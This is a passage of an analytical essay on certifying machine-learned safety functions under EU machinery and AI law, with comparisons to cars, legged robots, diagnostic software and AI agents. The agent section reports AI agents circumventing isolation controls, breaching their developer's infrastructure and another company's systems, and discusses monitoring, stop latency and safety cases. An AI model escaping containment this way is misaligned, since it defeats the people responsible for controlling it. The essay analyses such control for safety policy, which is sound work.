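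Third, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not specify what correction involves. Mahler understands it as a way to interrupt or correct unintended actions and compares it with human oversight under the EU's AI Act. On a truck, correction could mean stopping the learning, restoring the last approved model or reducing the speed. Since "at all times" includes times without a network connection, at least one of these should work from the truck itself.

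### The five-year log of software versions

Under a separate duty, all control systems, whether or not they learn, must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine was placed on the market or put into service. This log must cover five years after each upload and, like the one-year records, exists only to show an authority that the machine conforms. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and make this information easily accessible at any time. A buyer can therefore compare the version on the truck with the one on the certificate, if the manufacturer gives each set of parameters its own version number.

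Because the two retention periods differ, an authority investigating an accident 18 months later can find out which version of the detector was running but may no longer be able to find out what it output. The authority could still run the old version on staged scenes if the manufacturer has kept the parameters.

The technical documentation partly fills the gap for frozen models. For autonomous machines in which sensor data controls safety-related operations, it must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes used. This duty applies however "self-evolving" is interpreted. For a trained model, this description is also more informative than the source code, which the authorities can request if they need it to check compliance.

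### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. A learned system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed a third-party conformity assessment. Its provider then had to meet the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

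*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which systems in Section B products are high-risk, but most of its requirements no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

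Ståhl and Romani consider workers' safeguards unsettled until then. They are partly right, because the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and for about eighteen months learned safety functions may be on the market without specific legal requirements for the quality of their training data. But the same 2026 law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have brought those rules into force any sooner. The added danger for machinery is that the Commission could miss the deadline or write weaker requirements, although the law obliges it to ensure a consistent level of protection.

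In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk systems meet the corresponding requirements of Annex III, which helps those that want to prepare early. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the legislation doesn't guarantee. Manufacturers are indeed free not to use the standards.

The 2026 law also narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A component now fulfills one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. According to the law's recitals, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance don't qualify. A company might therefore describe a learned braking system as driver assistance to keep it out of the high-risk class. Ståhl and Romani fear that further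 narrowing would exclude critical systems of this kind.

The definition limits this tactic because a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A learned brake that fails to act when a driver relies on it could well qualify. The European Union did not change the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a safety function, so relabeling a protective stop as assistance doesn't remove it from Annex I or Annex III.

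The dispute over frozen models also affects the AI requirements, because a system is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a truck needs no notified body, it may also be exempt from the requirements that apply from 2028. Wolny and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a new harmonised standard could move a separately sold frozen detector out of the high-risk class, since its manufacturer could then assess it without a third party. A recital in the 2026 law casts doubt on this. It describes manufacturers of products with high-risk AI relying on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, which implies that a system can remain high-risk even when no notified body is involved. However, the recital refers to products in Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

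### What the notified bodies agreed

The notified bodies for machinery coordinate their practice through recommendations, which they apply as general guidance. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) includes three that are relevant here. The notified bodies approved these three in June 2025, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them that November. None defines self-evolving behaviour.

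The first confirms that for machinery under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine. This follows the text of Annex I, and the 2026 law doesn't affect it. The limit creates a practical problem, because the notified body can't judge whether a detector is good enough without knowing the truck's speed, brakes and route, which it doesn't certify.

The second recommendation concerns which notified bodies may examine learned safety functions. It allows a notified body for machinery to check the AI Act's requirements without being a full notified body under that Act, provided it meets some of the Act's conditions for such bodies. The recommendation takes its wording from Article 43(3) of the AI Act. That article has not applied to machinery since July 2026, so the new law appears to have made the recommendation obsolete.

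Its main conclusion probably still holds, because a notified body for machinery will check the AI requirements once they are in Annex III. Its conditions on competence are less certain to hold, because the Commission's new power covers health and safety requirements for products, not qualifications for notified bodies. The Machinery Regulation's own rules will therefore have to ensure that examiners understand machine learning.

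The third recommendation is about timing. A certificate issued before 20 January 2027 can't be used until that date, but its five-year validity period starts on the day of issue. A manufacturer that obtained one on 20 September 2026 therefore loses four months. The 2026 law doesn't change this either.

### Guidance and standards in preparation

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that could address the dispute over frozen models. The guide was still unfinished in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the Commission's expert group. AI was one of the topics, and the group planned to approve the guide by written consultation, chapter by chapter if necessary. The Commission confirmed that the guide would not be binding. A clear statement in it would still influence notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, but a court could disagree.

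At the same meeting, the Commission reported that a review of about 670 existing harmonised standards was nearly complete. It intended to list some of them with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. These restrictions matter for Part B products, which manufacturers may assess without a notified body only if the standards cover all the relevant requirements. Even a conventional laser scanner could need a notified body if no listed standard covers the new rules on protecting its software against corruption. The European standards bodies were aiming to publish a standard for this, EN 50742, in October 2026 and have it listed before January 2027.

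Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the products must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, protection against corruption, or both, which avoids re-examining parts that haven't changed.

IBF Solutions reports that the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the basic risk assessment standard, includes the content of an earlier technical report on machine learning and addresses unintended, self-developing behavior of AI. This will help manufacturers identify such hazards, but EN ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which alone gives no presumption of conformity.

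### Updates under American law

American law has no general counterpart to the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so a software update doesn't require the manufacturer to revisit one. The employer has a continuing duty to keep the workplace free of recognized serious hazards, including any the updated truck poses to workers. It makes little difference to that duty whether the supplier planned the update or whether the change would be "substantial" in the European sense.

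This avoids arguments about definitions, but it puts much of the burden on the company that knows least about the model. A warehouse operator may not learn that a remote update changed how its trucks detect people until one of them fails to stop. The operator can ask in the purchase contract for some of what the EU requires by law, such as a readable version number and a log of updates. It can also ask for things the Machinery Regulation doesn't expressly give a buyer, such as notice before each update, test results for the new version, and the right to keep the old version until its staff have tried the new one on the floor.

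## Whether the same method can certify other learned systems

A truck with a learned planner and an independent safety scanner can be safe even if nobody has certified the planner. Nothing in the reasoning behind this design is specific to trucks, so it might also apply to cars, medical software or AI programs that operate computers. It rests on five premises:

1. Measurable harm: engineers can describe the danger in quantities that a simple sensor measures, such as distance and speed.
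2. A safe state: the machine can reach a condition in which it threatens no one, and can reach it in time.
3. Independence: the protective function doesn't depend on the learned part.
4. Demonstrable reliability: the manufacturer can show how seldom the protective function fails.
5. Controlled conditions: someone decides where the machine works and who may be there.

If all five are true, the learned part needs no safety certificate of its own, because the protective function will almost always stop the machine in time, whatever the learned part does.

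Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues give this conclusion some support in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar. They hold that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a machine learning component, so a safety score for a model alone makes no sense. They also expect mathematical verification to help most with monitors and "safety wrappers" placed around a learned component, and think it is unlikely to become feasible for neural networks themselves. A scanner with its safety controller is such a wrapper.

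### Objections and replies

A sensor measures only a proxy for harm. The dock coordinator who died under a truck's raised forks was probably outside the sensor's detection field, so a correct reading didn't protect him. Still, that kind of gap has a fixed shape, and an engineer can find it by drawing the field, which isn't possible for the set of people a trained detector overlooks. Someone has to look for the gap, though, and nobody had closed it on that truck.

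Stopping isn't always safe. A truck that stops abruptly may throw its load, and one that stops after pinning someone against a rack keeps them pinned. A defender of the method can answer that stopping only has to be safer than driving on, and that engineers can handle the exceptions one at a time, for example by limiting deceleration or giving workers a way to move a stopped truck by hand. The exceptions are few enough to handle this way because a stopped truck stays upright without power.

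Even an independent planner, which can't touch the scanner, affects how often the scanner has to act, which is why ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety doesn't treat such a planner as harmless. In the worst case, the planner steers at people all day, and every dangerous fault in the protective function leads to a collision. If the operator takes the truck out of service afterward, each fault causes at most one collision. For the earlier fleet of 1,000 trucks at the limit for PL d, that means about six collisions a year. Independence therefore limits the damage from these faults even with the worst planner. If six collisions a year is too many, the manufacturer also has to limit how often the planner brings trucks near people.

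The failure rate behind a performance level doesn't include programming mistakes, such as a wrong speed limit for a protective field. Engineers can look for these mistakes directly because the protective function is small. A scanner may have a hundred fields, but a tester can check each one at its edges, and a reviewer can read the entire program that switches between them. These checks don't prove that there are no mistakes, but nobody can check a network with millions of parameters in the same way.

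The assumption that conditions stay controlled is probably the weakest one for trucks, because people can change the site or the routes long after the supplier has left, as the shortcut beside the rack suggests. But a workplace has someone with the authority and the legal duty to restore control, and the truck can enforce some conditions itself, for example by not taking a route with too little clearance. The assumption still depends on people checking the site for as long as the trucks run.

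### A car at highway speed

A car traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 m to stop, 15 m before the brakes take hold and 75 m while braking, so its protective field would have to be at least that long. In ordinary traffic, the next car may be only 45 m ahead, so a car that had to stop for anything in the field could not drive on a busy highway.

To shorten the field, the protective function would have to assume that the car ahead will keep moving. It would then have to tell a moving car from a stationary obstacle and predict what the car's driver will do, which is the job of the perception system it is supposed to guard against. Stopping in a highway lane is also dangerous because of the traffic behind, and reaching the shoulder requires steering and a view of the next lane.

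The premise of controlled conditions fails first, which also undermines the premises of a safe state and independence. A warehouse manager can lower the speed limit in a crowded aisle or keep pedestrians out, but a carmaker can't do either on a public road.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) call such surroundings an open context, in which developers can't foresee every situation the vehicle will meet. They consider this the root of the problem for automated vehicles in general. A car with only hand-written rules would face it too, so freezing the model or making its decisions easier to explain wouldn't restore the missing premise. They want manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use, revise their assumptions when the evidence contradicts them and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

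A simple independent brake can still reduce the harm. If the brake reacts to a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead, the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 23 m/s, with 60% of its original kinetic energy. This reduction is useful but doesn't make the learned driver safe. At 5 m/s, the same car needs less than 5 m to stop, so the argument for trucks could work for a slow shuttle on a closed industrial site, even though the shuttle is a road vehicle.

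### A robot that falls when its power is cut

When a truck loses power, its brakes engage and it stays where it is. When a two-legged robot loses power, it falls over. If it is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and topples like a uniform rod hinged at the feet, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 1,000 kg truck carries at 1 m/s. With *g* as the acceleration due to gravity and *L* as the robot's height, its head reaches the floor at

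v = √(3gL)

or about 7 m/s. A safe state is the premise that fails here, because cutting the power, the last resort for a truck, causes the accident.

One remedy is to keep people out of reach of a fall. A circle with a radius of 1.7 m covers about nine square meters, and the area has to be larger if the robot is carrying something long. This is impractical for a robot that is supposed to hand parts to a worker. Another remedy is to have the robot stop walking but keep its balance, or lower itself to the floor before the power goes off. Both need working motors and a working balance controller throughout the maneuver, so the controller becomes part of the safety function.

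Whether the rest of the argument holds then depends on what the controller contains. If engineers specified its rules and only the robot's task planner is learned, the planner can stay uncertified, as on a truck. If the robot learned to balance through training, the learned part keeps it from falling on someone, so the independence condition fails as well.

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard is a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. In March 2026, DIN opened a project to adopt it in Germany as a European standard. Part 2 will cover integration.

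The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it still depends on controlled conditions. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls continuously. The published scope doesn't mention machine learning, although the central question for a robot that learned to walk is how to show that its balance controller is reliable.

### A model that reads lung scans

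Fibresolve is a program that analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its second version on 300 patients. Among the 137 patients who had the detailed scans the program is intended for, it identified 23 of the 40 with the disease and wrongly flagged 15 of the 97 with other lung diseases.

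The premise that harm can be measured does not hold here. No simple sensor can detect that one of those 17 results is wrong. The researchers relied on panels of specialists to establish the correct diagnoses, and the panels had surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients. An equally good independent check would require the operation that the program is meant to help patients avoid.

A diagnostic program also has no cautious output equivalent to a robot stopping. A false negative can delay treatment, and a false positive can lead to the wrong treatment. The program could decline to answer and leave the decision to the doctor, but that would require a way to detect that its answer was unreliable.

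The doctor can serve as the independent protective function only if they judge the scan before seeing the program's result. A doctor who sees "no fibrosis" first may look less carefully at the scan, much as a worker who expects a truck to slow down may step out without looking.

### An agent with access to computer systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of the harm it could do is easy to limit. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, and a payment system can refuse anything above a fixed sum. In these cases permissions work like a protective field, because they limit the harm without anyone having to know why the model chose an action.

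The difficulty grows as the agent is allowed to do more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, summarizes the protections at each stage. Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

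| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by individuals and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

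The research stage resembles the design of a truck with a separate scanner. OpenAI considers alignment alone insufficient to prevent harm at this stage and relies mainly on barriers outside the model. A fairly simple monitor can also detect whether a model has reached the internet.

The assumption that reliability can be demonstrated fails at this stage. Engineers can estimate how often a transistor breaks because it doesn't search for ways to fail, but an agent trained to complete tasks may search for a way past whatever blocks it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that agents in an internal security test circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually attack the isolation controls. This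 resembles testing a protective field at its edges, but nobody has a complete list of the places where the isolation could fail.

Stopping a learned system quickly enough is also a problem. When a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has a central control that stops the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. One of its research projects used 10,000 agents. If each agent acted every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions in those 35 seconds. Stopping the agents also doesn't recall files they have already sent.

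Harm is also no longer measurable when an agent can act outside its isolated environment. An agent with permission to send email can send a report to a customer or a trade secret to a competitor, and the two messages may be the same size and use the same server. Telling them apart requires interpreting their content. In practice, another trained model would likely do this, and it may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

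### Approving changes in advance

When no independent function can protect people, someone has to examine the learned part itself, and the examination goes out of date with the next version. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

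The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what results each new version must achieve. The third, an impact assessment, weighs benefits and risks. The method covers models that engineers retrain and models that update automatically. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The guidance isn't binding. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts.

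The first version of Fibresolve, for example, used only the scan. Under its plan, the manufacturer added a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old model for patients without a lung measurement. The new version had to meet the original device's statistical targets, and neither its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) nor its specificity (the share of others it correctly clears) could fall by more than ten percentage points.

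Both versions analyzed the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, conclude that the new version is no worse. The data support that conclusion but don't show that the new version is better, since the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease.

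Under the ten-point margin, a version that misses five more sick people in every hundred could pass if the test included enough patients. Such a margin would be useless for a truck's personnel detection, which may have to miss fewer than one person in ten million. Repeated tests on the same patients would also provide weaker evidence if developers used the results to choose among later versions.

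Evidence about the method as a whole is limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, which shows that manufacturers use them but not that patients are safer. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, with a rate of 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. Neither recall study compares AI devices with and without a change plan.

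Recalls and accident reports also miss gradual loss of accuracy, the kind of failure that matters most for a changing model. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that such a loss isn't a reportable event, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's database. They also criticize the rules for specifying what manufacturers must do but not how to do it. For example, the rules don't specify which measurement should trigger a return to the old version.

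Their own system approves, restricts or rejects each retrained model and separately raises an alarm if the version in use seems to be at risk. In one test, it had to detect patient data from a different hospital, and with batches of 500 patients it always did so without false alarms. It detects changes in the data but not in what the data mean for the diagnosis, and its thresholds are illustrative.

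Developers also have to foresee a change to include it in the plan. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a European proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices, and objects that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes when they apply. The EU's AI Act already exempts predefined changes from a new conformity assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be.

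This limit is partly deliberate, because a plan broad enough to cover any change would not specify what was being approved. For trucks, a plan of this kind could define what a manufacturer must have foreseen for an update not to count as a substantial modification, which the Machinery Regulation leaves open. The plan would have to state, for example, how many crouching people each new version must detect before it may run on a truck.

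### Arguing from a safety case

A safety case is broader than a change plan because it gives the reasons for believing that the system is safe enough at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a precise claim about what "safe" means. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also ask for the scope within which the argument holds. They see the method's flexibility as an advantage because developers can choose tests that suit a particular system.

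In the car industry, assessors can check a safety case for completeness against UL 4600, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside the vehicle. Nolte and colleagues explain that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers start from existing safety requirements for the whole vehicle and trace these to requirements for the model. The document gives no specific method for doing so. A developer may know that the car must not hit pedestrians but not what share of pedestrians the camera is allowed to miss in a single image. According to ISO/PAS 8800, retraining in use may also be subject to other requirements.

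Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed the method for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* and cited its use in six British industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who want to rethink the foundations of such cases, observe that both Clymer and Buhl justify the approach by its record in safety-critical industries. That record can't simply carry over to AI, because a safety case for a reactor can draw on physical laws and decades of data about pumps and valves, and a developer of a new language model has neither for its behavior.

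OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

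Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer could use tests to argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This kind of argument is already losing force. After agents broke out of their isolation and into another company's systems, a developer can hardly argue that its model is incapable of computer intrusion. It has to argue that its safeguards work, which is harder to show because the model may act against them.

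Who judges the argument matters as much as its structure. The FDA can refuse a change plan. At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, an internal group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI also uses outside testers before it releases its most capable models. These reviewers may be competent and strict, but a company that approves its own safety case is like a truck maker that declares its own conformity, except that the company has no established standard to measure itself against.

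Little direct evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents, as Wolny and colleagues acknowledge for machinery. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that safety cases are hard to compare because neither their structure nor their use is standardized. OpenAI's September incident offers some evidence for layered safeguards, since monitoring detected a breach that isolation had failed to prevent. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. This supports having a second safeguard and acting when the first fails. A company could do both without writing a safety case, although a written case would identify in advance which claims a breach would disprove.

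### Rules for each sector or one general law

The case for a general law is strongest for systems that aren't tied to one sector. The same agent may write hospital software and plan truck routes, and neither medical nor machinery law covers the company that trained its model. OpenAI advocates "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in the United States, under which duties would depend on what a model can do. Such laws already exist in part. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that relates its safety practices to a California law on advanced AI and to the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

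A general law can also protect people when sector rules lag behind, which is why Ståhl and Romani worry about the AI Act's 2026 change for machinery.

The arguments for sector rules start from the fact that the same error has different consequences in different machines. Nolte and colleagues object to separating "AI" problems too sharply from the rest of safety engineering, since much of the risk of an automated car comes from the road. They also say the AI Act defines AI so broadly that any sufficiently complex system of hand-written rules could qualify. These objections support assessing the car or truck first, and then what the model does in it.

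Afdideh and colleagues note that makers of medical AI in Europe must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the AI Act's concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the medical device rules. A manufacturer may therefore have to analyze the same software update twice, using a different test each time to decide whether the update needs a new assessment.

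For a product with a defined use, the sector approach seems better, because an assessor can ask how far the truck travels before it stops or how many patients the program misses. The sector approach can't replace a general law for the developers of general-purpose models. If a language model chose a truck's route, machinery law could govern the truck's limits and a general law could govern how the developer contained and tested the model. The truck maker couldn't contain and test the model itself, since it may have access only to the model's answers.

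### Machinery as a model for harms that are not physical

Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues treat the older safety industries as a useful model for advanced AI, and the research stage at OpenAI lends them some support. Engineers there used measures that don't require the harm to be physical: they isolated the model, set limits outside it and built a stop that doesn't depend on the code of individual experiments. If the central control becomes unavailable, model output also stops, just as a truck's brakes engage when they lose power.

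However, OpenAI's doubts about matching the rigor of aviation are about more than a lack of practice. A new truck is usually a variation on an old one, so experience with earlier brakes and scanners still applies. But a more capable model may do things no earlier model could, in which case tests of earlier models are of little use in assessing it.

Another difference, suggested by Afdideh and colleagues' point about gradual decline, is that harm from a diagnostic model can be harder to notice than a truck accident. When a truck hits someone, the people involved know that it happened, where and when, but a patient with a single test result can't see that a model is slowly becoming less accurate. Machinery law relies heavily on accidents to reveal what designers overlooked, whereas a regulator of diagnostic software has to compare results across many patients to find the harm.

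People may also disagree about whether harm has occurred at all, though not in a case like a broken leg. For experts diagnosing lung fibrosis from scans, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite agreement scores of about 0.48 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Unlike the 70 mm width of a test cylinder, a diagnostic model's error rate depends partly on which experts supplied the correct answers.
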